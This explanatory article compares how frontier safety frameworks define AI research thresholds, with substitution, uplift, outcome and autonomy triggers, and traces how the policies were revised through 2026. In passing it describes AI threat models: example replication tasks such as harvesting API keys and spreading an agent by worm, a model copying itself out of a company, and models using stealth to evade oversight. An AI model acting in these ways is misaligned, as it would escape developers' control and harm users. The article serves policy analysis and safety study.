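# AI research capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, compared with tests of autonomy

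## What are AI research thresholds, and what did they replace?

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its own most capable models, known as frontier models. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra precautions, such as giving an amateur real help in making a biological weapon, and sets out which safeguards should follow once a model has them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) lists the usual parts: capability levels that could pose severe risk, procedures for detecting when a model reaches one, mitigation plans drawn up in advance, and a role for outside parties where appropriate. Most safeguards are either security measures, which protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, or deployment measures, which limit what users, or the model itself, can do with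 its abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

Several of these frameworks set levels for AI research as well as for weapons and hacking. An AI research threshold marks the point at which a model could automate AI research and development, or greatly speed it up. The idea is only a few years old. The earliest frameworks concentrated on a model's ability to act and survive on its own, and the three leading companies moved away from that focus between October 2024 and April 2025. The change matters because AI can make research much faster while people still choose the goals and approve the steps. Whether a framework covers this kind of acceleration depends on what its threshold measures.

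### Why faster AI research counts as a danger

AI research is largely a cycle of experiments. A researcher has an idea for training a model better, writes code to try it, trains one or more small models on specialised chips, reads the results and decides what deserves a larger run. All of this takes labour, but the experiments also take compute, or time on chips shared across the company, and researchers often have to wait for it to test good ideas. AI models can take over much of the labour without adding any chips, so ten times as much code need not mean ten times as much progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) already stated that a model able to carry out open-ended research tasks would speed up the work at once, but that limited access to compute would still hold it back.

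In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic roughly estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to May 2024. More efficient algorithms added a further 2.8-fold a year, and improvements made after the main training run added another 3-fold, though this last figure was an informal guess. Multiplying the three gives an effective scaleup of about 35-fold a year. Effective scaleup is growth in training compute times growth in algorithmic efficiency, which here includes the improvements made after training. Better methods are the part of this progress that human or AI researchers produce, and by these estimates they contributed a factor of 8.4, compared with 4.2 from hardware.

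The most common worry about faster AI research is that it will leave too little time to deal with new risks. When Anthropic adopted its first AI research threshold, it warned of advances "potentially outpacing our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the example of a step between model generations that shrinks to four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, which puts the old interval at about twenty weeks. If testing a new model and building its safeguards takes six weeks, the old interval leaves fourteen weeks to spare, but at the new pace the next generation arrives before that work is done. Legislatures and regulators work far more slowly than that, and Google DeepMind (2025) listed the problem as unresolved, noting that security and deployment measures might not be enough to let social institutions keep adapting while AI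 development accelerates.

Faster AI research also brings other dangers forward. If a model two generations away could help a terrorist group build a weapon, defences against that weapon would have to be ready sooner. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework accordingly treats research ability as a "cross-cutting risk factor" for other routes to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2024) had earlier stressed theft, because anyone with enough computing power and a stolen model that could run the whole research process might soon hold systems more powerful than any that the framework's other levels describe.

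AI systems could also build better AI systems, which would then speed up the next round of improvement. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term "intelligence explosion" for a runaway version of it.

Faster AI research brings dangers sooner and leaves less time to respond, whether or not people are involved. A regulator who has four weeks instead of twenty is no better off if a person approved each experiment. Human involvement matters for a separate worry, that a model might pursue its own aims while doing the research. People who read the plans and approve the runs have at least some chance of noticing this. It is hard to say how good that chance is, and it presumably falls as the volume of AI work grows.

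### Four kinds of trigger

Developers have tried to define the point at which AI research capability becomes dangerous in several ways, and many real thresholds combine more than one. An invented example shows how these definitions differ.

In laboratory A, AI runs the whole research cycle for months without human intervention, proposing ideas, writing code, launching experiments and choosing what to do next. The models are poor at telling promising ideas from bad ones, so A advances at half its former pace and spends more on each improvement than a human team would have. In laboratory B, people set the goals and approve every large experiment, while AI writes nearly all the code, analyses the results and suggests many of the ideas. B advances twice as fast as it did before.

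| Trigger | When it goes off | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution threshold | A model could do the work of human AI researchers at a comparable cost | No: the loop costs too much | Depends on which researchers |
| Uplift threshold | A model makes each human researcher more productive by a stated amount | No: no researchers take part | Yes, if the stated amount is modest |
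| Outcome threshold | AI progress itself speeds up by a stated amount, and AI is a likely cause | No: progress has slowed | Yes, if the stated amount is twofold or less |
| Autonomy test | The research runs without human decisions, however fast or slow it is | Yes | No |

Laboratory A triggers only the autonomy test. Laboratory B triggers the uplift and outcome thresholds. Whether it also triggers the substitution threshold is unclear, because its AI could probably replace a junior researcher who runs other people's experiments, but nobody has shown that it could replace the people who choose the goals. An autonomy test used alone would therefore flag Laboratory A and miss Laboratory B, which is the one that matters to anyone concerned about speed.

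Uplift (the gain in researchers' productivity) and outcome (the gain in the pace of progress) are easy to confuse. They differ because researchers share a limited supply of compute. If AI made every researcher at B twice as productive, B's progress would probably speed up by less than that, since the number of chips would stay the same. A doubling of progress therefore suggests that productivity much more than doubled, unless B also bought more chips. Anthropic (2026), for example, reworded its threshold in April 2026 because "doubling" could have meant either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers.

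### Autonomy as the first alarm

Anthropic (2023) issued version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would move up to ASL-3 if it could substantially help with catastrophic misuse or if it showed "autonomous replication in the lab", meaning early signs that it could gather resources, run copies of itself and survive in the world while avoiding shutdown.

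Anthropic's replication test would use tasks that a human expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours. The model would work from an internet-connected command line with a budget of about $1,000 per attempt, and the human operator would answer no questions. One success in ten tries would count as a pass, because Anthropic reasoned that a model with that success rate could probably be improved quickly. A model that passed half the tasks would reach the threshold. The first tasks listed as examples were to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's API to harvest customers' access keys, and to write a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent to unprotected machines.

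AI research came up only in a tentative sketch of ASL-4, where Anthropic listed "Autonomous AI research" as one of three possible criteria. Although the label referred to autonomy, the description was about the theft of a model whose weights would massively boost a malicious AI development programme. Neither the label nor the description covered faster research inside Anthropic.

OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 put research and replication into a single category, "Model autonomy", with four levels from Low to Critical. At High, a model could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a real production codebase, tasks that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. Any one of three abilities would make a model Critical:

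- surviving and replicating profitably in the wild with minimal human instruction
- copying itself out of the company past the security then in force
- conducting AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a method that halves the compute needed

OpenAI justified the grouping by describing autonomy as a prerequisite for self-improvement, escape and acquiring resources. A model that improves itself without help needs autonomy almost by definition. But a company can use AI to help improve its models without the AI being autonomous, as in the case of laboratory B. The High level came closer to covering that case, since OpenAI's stated rationale was that a model able to solve open-ended tasks would immediately speed up AI research. But OpenAI defined the level by the tasks a model could execute and set no figure for the speedup.

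Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a framework that separated autonomy from AI research. Its "Autonomy level 1" described a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. A separate domain, machine learning research and development, had two levels. A model would reach the first if its wide use could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It would reach the second if it could fully automate the research pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Google DeepMind was the first of the three companies to give AI research its own domain, and the first level in that domain already counted acceleration whether or not people directed the work.

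### The turn towards speed and replacement

In October 2024, Anthropic demoted autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint and, unlike with some later revisions, explained why. The company wrote that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It had since concluded that the abilities in question, at the levels it first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". Passing half of those tasks no longer seemed dangerous enough by itself to require the stronger safeguards.

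The new checkpoint still used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but it covered a wide range of software engineering work. If a model could do these tasks unaided, Anthropic would test it more fully, and it aimed to be at or near its ASL-3 security standard by then. If a model fell short, Anthropic would treat that as sufficient to rule out the new AI research threshold as well. Anthropic therefore still used an autonomy test to screen models for the threshold that had replaced it. This screening is safe only if a model too weak to finish a few hours of engineering alone is also too weak to accelerate research greatly under human direction. That was a reasonable assumption for the models of 2024, though Anthropic did not defend it in the policy.

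A model would reach Anthropic's AI research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, or if it caused a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic said it added the threshold because safeguards might not keep pace with AI progress, and also because the ability to advance AI research might be an early sign that models could soon automate research in other fields.

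In March 2025 Anthropic made the two conditions into separate thresholds. As Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines them:

- **AI R&D-4** is the ability to take over the whole job of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. This is a substitution threshold, though the definition contains no explicit condition on cost.
- **AI R&D-5** is the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". A model would reach it if Anthropic observed or projected that the effective training compute of the world's most capable model would grow in one year by as much as it had grown in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. This is an outcome threshold.

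At the scaleup rate given earlier, 35-fold a year, two years of progress come to 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which the second definition rounds to about 1,000. Fitting that into one year would require progress in methods to more than double its pace. If hardware kept to its usual 4.2-fold annual growth, better methods would have to supply a factor of about 290 in a year, instead of the usual 8.4. Because these gains compound, that is roughly 2.7 times the normal pace. The definition refers to an ability to "cause" the acceleration, but its numerical test counts growth from every source, so a sudden wave of chip purchases could raise the number without any help from AI.

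AI R&D-5 places no condition on who makes the decisions. A laboratory where people direct the AI would reach it as readily as one where AI works without human direction, provided the overall rate of AI progress increased enough. Yet Anthropic kept both thresholds under the heading "Autonomous AI Research and Development", which is misleading for AI R&D-5.

Anthropic presented the split as a clarification of which thresholds would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, and gave no separate argument for it. After the split, AI R&D-4 required the ASL-3 security standard and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. AI R&D-5 required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which would protect the model weights against theft by states. Anthropic had already said in its October 2024 policy that it expected to need the higher security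 especially in the case of dramatic acceleration.

Google DeepMind had dropped its autonomy domain a month earlier, in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025). A footnote in the framework explains that most of the advanced risk was "now covered by our misalignment section", a new part about models that might deliberately undermine human control. The company's analysis suggested that the risk of people misusing a self-replicating model could be handled with ordinary deployment measures and security at the second level of a scale published by RAND, an American research institute. The 2024 autonomy level had described a model able to rent hardware and copy itself, while the new section described one with enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, to get around basic oversight.

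The same revision changed the research levels. The first now covered models that could accelerate AI development, or had already accelerated it, to a pace substantially faster than in 2020–2024. The example given was a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which replaced the earlier tripling of algorithmic progress. The second level still required full automation of the research pipeline, but now at a cost competitive with humans who use AI tools. Google DeepMind did not explain the new figures in the framework. It labelled the first level "uplift", although that level is an outcome threshold in the sense used here, and the second "autonomy", although that level is defined by cost and replacement and is mainly a substitution threshold.

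OpenAI completed the shift in April 2025 by splitting "Model autonomy" into three categories. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, which means that OpenAI measures it for each covered release and prepares safeguards for it. Autonomous replication and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, became research categories. OpenAI studies these further, but they have no High or Critical levels of their own. The entry for long-range autonomy still requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reaches High or Critical in a tracked category.

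OpenAI gave the fullest explanation of the three companies. It singled out self-improvement because of the danger of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", which it considered plausible, new and possibly irreversible. It added that the tests for self-improvement differ from those for autonomy and replication, and that the threat models for those two were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the change, requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and net new, and its harm to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

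The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that the three were distinct threats but objected to the demotion. He argued that autonomy was advancing quickly and that a benchmark published that week suggested models were already close to being able to replicate themselves. He also rejected the principle behind the change, that a company should guard only against harms whose course it can describe in advance.

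His objection is strongest on replication, where OpenAI replaced a trigger with only further study. On research, he complained instead that the threshold had risen, and the two texts support him. Under the 2023 wording, a model that found and confirmed a twofold saving in compute without human help would have been Critical. Under the 2025 wording, it would have to be a superhuman research scientist, or else cause a new generation of models to arrive in a fifth of the usual time and sustain that pace for several months. A slow closed loop with one good discovery, like laboratory A's, would have met the old threshold but not the new one. Laboratory B's doubling also falls short of the new Critical level and could count only at the lower level, High, which OpenAI now defines by the help each researcher receives.

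## What does Anthropic's threshold measure?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single AI research threshold. It has revised the definition twice since then. The current definition is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. It covers AI systems that could do all the work of large teams of leading researchers, or speed it up enormously, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

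For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research. It thinks this field probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than other fields. It also argues that faster AI research could by itself make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly.

Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. It will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research.

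### Replacing the research staff

The substitution path depends on what the models could do, whether or not Anthropic uses them that way. The company could keep its whole research staff and still meet the condition.

This is a much higher bar than AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the job of one entry-level, remote-only researcher. The new condition covers everyone, including the senior people who decide what to work on. Anthropic wrote on February 10, 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling out the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold two weeks later. It notes in the new policy that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible, but version 3.4 contains none for AI research.

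Anthropic considers a cost competitive if it is within a factor of five. It does not explain the figure or say which costs count. On the natural reading, if the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for up to $5 billion would qualify. This limit is generous enough that laboratory A, the slow but fully automated one in the earlier example, might meet it. Laboratory A would presumably still fall short of the threshold, because its models are worse than research staff at picking ideas and so do not fully substitute for them.

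A company that watched only for full substitution could miss a large speedup in research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, one of the periodic public assessments that the new policy requires, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low because Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research fully. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk from that model was very low but objected to this reasoning. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people set the overall direction, and progress could still speed up massively. The threshold's acceleration path could catch this.

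### Doubling the pace of progress

Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration has two parts. The company must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which aggregate AI capabilities improve. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible for the doubling, in a way that makes even greater acceleration seem likely.

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective scaleup of 3 × 3, or ninefold. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so two such years give 9 × 9, or 81-fold. A developer that achieved an 81-fold scaleup in one year would therefore have doubled its rate. In general, if the normal yearly scaleup is *g*, the doubled rate is *g*² a year. The threefold figures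 are only an example, and the ninefold baseline is well below Anthropic's 2024 estimate of about 35-fold a year.

Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough. Suppose, using the figures in its own example, that AI makes every researcher twice as productive and that algorithms then improve twice as fast, so efficiency rises ninefold in a year instead of threefold. If compute still grows threefold, the effective scaleup is 27-fold, which is a year and a half of normal progress instead of two years. Reaching 81-fold with the same growth in compute would require a 27-fold gain from algorithms, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

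Even that assumes researchers never wait for chips. If they do, their productivity has to rise further. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' productivity. Tripling the pace would then require a ninefold rise in productivity. A company whose staff had doubled their output with AI could still be far from this threshold.

The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast, without waiting for a year of fast progress to show up in its data. The definition does not limit how far ahead Anthropic may forecast or state how confident it must be. Anthropic relied on this clause when it declared the threshold met in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) quotes the company's securities filing, in which Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and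 its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

"Aggregate capabilities" is also a loose term. In the definition, Anthropic does not tie it to a particular index or specify whether it means progress in its own models or across the whole industry. The earlier AI R&D-5 threshold at least referred to the most capable model in the world.

To count as a doubling, the new rate must be twice as fast as each of two baselines:

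- the rate that Anthropic would expect if AI were making no significant contribution to AI research
- the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has actually observed without such a contribution, where "extended" means over at least three model generations

Nobody can observe the expected rate without AI, so someone has to estimate how fast a company with the same chips and staff would be moving if its researchers had little help from AI. That estimate gets harder as fewer people remember working that way. The past record is more certain. The minimum of three generations applies to this record, not to the new doubling, so Anthropic can declare the threshold met without waiting for three fast generations. The minimum also prevents a single exceptional model from setting the baseline. Because the new rate must be double both baselines, the higher one determines whether the threshold is met.

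The requirement about causes fixes a weakness in AI R&D-5, which a sudden wave of chip purchases could have triggered. In Anthropic's example, a 27-fold increase in compute and the usual threefold gain in algorithms would also produce an 81-fold increase, without any help from AI. Version 3.4 excludes a doubling that results from more compute, more staff or a general rise in productivity. But the standard of proof for AI's role is low, because it only has to be "plausible" that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of "research and/or engineering". Automated engineering could therefore be enough even if people still did all of the scientific thinking. Elsewhere in the same definition, Anthropic uses a stricter standard, reasons that "likely" relate to automation, and it does not reconcile the two.

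Anthropic's threshold requires an expectation of further acceleration, which may exclude large speedups that level off. Suppose AI coding tools double the pace of progress and a chip shortage then prevents any further gain. The scaleup would be 81-fold this year and in each of the next two years. Progress would stay twice as fast as before while the shortage lasted, but on the natural reading the threshold would not be met, because the speedup does not cause further acceleration. Laboratory B, where people direct the research and AI has doubled its pace, would therefore meet the threshold only if its progress also seemed likely to get faster still.

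Anthropic regards the doubling as a warning, not the danger itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes a passage from the company's August 2026 report that describes the most acute threat as a compounding process with an effective scaleup of roughly 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. At a normal rate of ninefold a year, that much progress would take between three and ten years. At the 2024 estimate of 35-fold, it would take between two and six and a half. The baseline matters because doubling a rate of 35-fold a year gives about 1,200-fold, which is already just inside the range for the most acute threat, so the warning would arrive together with the mildest version of the danger.

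### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

| Version | In force from | Ways to meet the threshold | Baseline for the doubling | Further acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Acceleration | AI progress in 2018–2024 | Not mentioned |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Substitution or acceleration | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | "Could" follow |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Substitution or acceleration | The expected rate and also the fastest extended progress observed, both without significant AI contributions | "Seems likely" to follow |

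Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold would be met once the company determined that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic called this test a "working operationalization". It resembled AI R&D-5 but did not include the thousandfold figure.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) removed the ambiguity between AI progress and researchers' productivity. It also introduced the substitution path, the attribution to automation and the worked example with 9 and 81, and shifted the test from what a model could do to what Anthropic observes or expects. It replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with an imagined present in which AI contributes little to research. The new baseline is more relevant to what AI is adding, but harder to check. Anthropic announced that the update did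 not significantly change the substance of the policy, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition in the policy's changelog.

Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with other matters. In the July revision, Anthropic settled a question that the April wording had left open, deciding that the threshold is not met if AI's help only offsets a slowdown in AI progress, or if progress slows despite that help. For example, progress might have slowed by half without AI, perhaps because good ideas had become harder to find. If AI's help exactly made up the loss, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before.

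Some invented cases show the effect of the additional baseline. In each, the past record is 1, and the other figures are multiples of it.

| Case | Expected pace without AI | Actual pace | A doubling under the April wording? | A doubling under the July wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady pace | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| AI exactly offsets a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| AI more than offsets a slowdown | 0.6 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
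| AI adds to a boom in chips | 1.5 | 2.5 | No | No |

Anthropic's explanation mentions only progress that is constant or slowing, but the July wording also excludes some cases where progress speeds up. In the case where AI more than offsets a slowdown, progress is 50 percent faster than the old record and more than half of it depends on AI, yet this does not count as a doubling under the July wording. The July test excludes some cases that would have passed the April test and admits no new ones, so the revision could only make the threshold harder to meet.

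Anthropic's reason is that if other factors keep slowing progress and AI keeps offsetting them, there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue instead of accelerating. This is reasonable for anyone worried about time to prepare, because regulators and safety teams have as long as they had before if new models arrive no faster. The argument is weaker if the slowdown is temporary. A company whose AI had been compensating for a shortage of chips might see its pace double soon after the shortage ended. The words "observe or expect" would let Anthropic count such a jump in advance if it foresaw the end of the shortage.

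In the same changelog entry, Anthropic says that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". This aim explains much of the change in wording. In February, a large enough speedup met the threshold. By July, the speedup had to be caused by AI, exceed anything seen before and seem likely to grow. The July wording comes closer to describing a feedback loop but leaves far more to judgement.

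Mowshowitz found the new definition harder to parse but acceptable. He is more troubled by the habit of revising thresholds as models approach them. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He would rather companies honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, and he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event.

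The timing gives his objection some weight. Anthropic changed the wording on July 8, one week before the date covered by its August Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by that date, July 15. But Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and four months later it declared the threshold met even under the stricter wording.

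### Capability, usage or outcome

The policy's table lists the threshold in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". The substitution path, which is a substitution threshold in the sense used here, fits the "capability" part of that heading because it concerns an ability that models either have or lack.

The acceleration path is an outcome threshold, and neither half of the label describes it well. The pace of progress depends on what the models can do, how heavily the company uses them, how many chips it has, and what its researchers choose to pursue. The same model might double the pace at a company with plenty of spare compute and barely affect it at one without, so testing a model in isolation cannot show whether this path is met. Neither path is an uplift threshold or an autonomy test, and whether people approve each step does not matter on the acceleration path.

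Under its policy, Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the AI research threshold, and some of the company's commitments depend on that label. But on the acceleration path, the pace of research crosses the threshold, not any particular model. On November 9, 2026, in the document published with its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced in its filing that the company had met it. As Zinner and Beacon Bot point out, both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

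## What do OpenAI's two self-improvement levels measure?

Anthropic has reworded its AI research threshold three times in 2026, while OpenAI still rates its models on a scale it set in April 2025. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a tracked category that month, with two levels, High and Critical. It defines the category as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, which includes more than a system improving itself.

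### High: an engineer for every researcher

A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer" as an assistant would. OpenAI measures this help against what those researchers could do in 2024. This is an uplift threshold, although OpenAI states the amount of uplift as a kind of employee instead of a percentage.

The definition of High refers to an assistant, which implies that a person chooses the problem and assigns the tasks. The level measures how much more that person gets done. Laboratory B, where people set the goals and AI writes nearly all the code, would very probably reach High. Laboratory A would not, because it has no researchers to assist and its research has slowed.

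It is hard to say how much an engineer would help, because the benefit varies between researchers. A researcher with many ideas and little time to code might get twice as much done, while one who already waits days for chips might gain almost nothing. OpenAI does not explain how to average over such cases, or whether "every" researcher literally has to benefit. If a model made a tenth of the staff five times as productive and did nothing for the rest, total output would rise by 40 percent, but most researchers would not have the equivalent of an assistant.

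High also doesn't require any particular pace of progress, which a limited supply of chips can slow no matter how much help researchers get. OpenAI treats the level as an early milestone, indicating that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". It wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety research, operations and security that Critical would require. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, calls this level "not too high" and says that models below it are not worrying in this category.

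### Critical: a generation in four weeks

A model reaches Critical if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators is enough:

- a leading indicator, which is "a superhuman research-scientist agent"
- a lagging indicator, which is that the model causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months"

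The leading indicator resembles a substitution threshold, but it is set above the level of human researchers and has no condition on cost. The lagging indicator is an outcome threshold. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks instead of about twenty as an example of the faster pace.

How much progress OpenAI would make before the lagging indicator was met depends on what "several months" means. In three months, or 13 weeks, at the Critical pace, OpenAI would complete just over three generations, which would have taken 65 weeks (about fifteen months) at the 2024 pace. In six months, it would complete six and a half generations, which would have taken 130 weeks (two and a half years).

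The Critical level mostly concerns research without people. Its description includes full automation, and its leading indicator concerns what an agent can do as a scientist, not how much it helps one. But the lagging indicator has no condition on who makes the decisions. If laboratory B reached a new generation every four weeks and kept that up, it would meet this indicator as worded, even if people approved every large experiment. Either indicator is sufficient under the definition, so a literal reading favours counting laboratory B as Critical, though OpenAI could argue that it falls short because the description says "fully automated".

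A large speedup can still fall short of Critical. A company that cut the interval from twenty weeks to five, with people directing the work, would be moving at four times its 2024 pace but would reach only High. OpenAI requires only stronger security at High, whereas at Critical it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI reports its ratings in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. In 2026 it released models in families, with Astra the most capable and Sol and Luna below it.

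| Model | Date | AI self-improvement rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Mid-2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22, 2026 | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17, 2026 | Below High |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests that the company introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol. They replaced one older test that models had nearly mastered and another that turned out to contain problems nobody could solve under the test conditions.

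- The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without a hint of what to look for.
- In KernelGen 1P, the model writes and speeds up kernels, the low-level programs that run on chips, for OpenAI's own hardware.
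- In NanoGPT, the model has one H100 chip and must train a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible. The score is the share of the baseline time that it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, which means training in a little over a quarter of the original time.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, the model has one H100 chip and five hours to improve a small open model on a given benchmark. It earns full marks if the result matches the existing instruction-tuned version of that model.
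- MLE-Bench Revised consists of 72 machine-learning competition problems, scored against a reference set of strong solutions.

GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 percent on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs. It did meaningfully better than GPT-5.6 Sol but fell below what OpenAI calls its indicative threshold for High. (An appendix OpenAI added later that month says the same result is below the Critical threshold, which is probably a slip.) OpenAI gives debugging special weight because bugs waste compute and delay results, and because it expects models to get good at debugging before other parts of research. Astra also did well on kernels and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on NanoGPT, though OpenAI warned that success with a small model does not show that Astra can design and run training at the frontier. The smaller GPT-6 models did slightly worse than their predecessors at debugging.

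These tests are a poor fit for the definition of High, which depends on how much more people accomplish with a model's help. In each test, the model works alone and is scored on the result. A model that fixed only half the bugs but narrowed down the cause of the others might save researchers most of their debugging time. The standard may also be stricter than the definition implies. OpenAI's staff had solved every bug in the set, but that took many experienced people, and a single mid-career engineer might well fix fewer than 32. The debugging score is therefore weak evidence that Astra gave researchers less help than such an engineer would.

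About eleven weeks after the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High but not GPT-6.2 Sol, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess High from additional assessments that are only informational. The card also contains a threat model for self-improvement, which Mowshowitz covers in a separate part of his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The threat modelling in the GPT-6 Astra card covered only biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

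### Three agent-workdays for each human one

Three days after rating GPT-6 Astra below High, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000.

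On these figures, agents accounted for about three quarters of the combined working hours. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, wrote in Fortune that agents were producing more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not how much research they produced. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the figure at 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, summed across agents that often run in parallel. Ten agents that each spend an hour on the same dead end add ten hours to the total.

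OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. OpenAI uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

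OpenAI gives several reasons why such figures overstate the effect on progress. As agents take over the easy parts of research, people spend more of their time on the parts that are hardest to automate, and those parts slow down everything else. Compute also limits progress. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had far more chips than in 2025, so agents do not explain the whole increase. OpenAI concluded that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as the usage figures, but added that the figures fit a common impression among its staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

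This reasoning explains why OpenAI was not close to Critical, which depends on the pace of progress, but it does much less to explain a rating below High. If agents doubled what researchers could do but a shortage of chips kept the pace of progress the same, each researcher would still have had the help of a very good assistant. The figures on supervision are more relevant to High, because an agent that needs steering through half a day's work is more like an intern than a mid-career engineer. The gap of more than tenfold between median and heavy users also suggests that the help was spread very unevenly.

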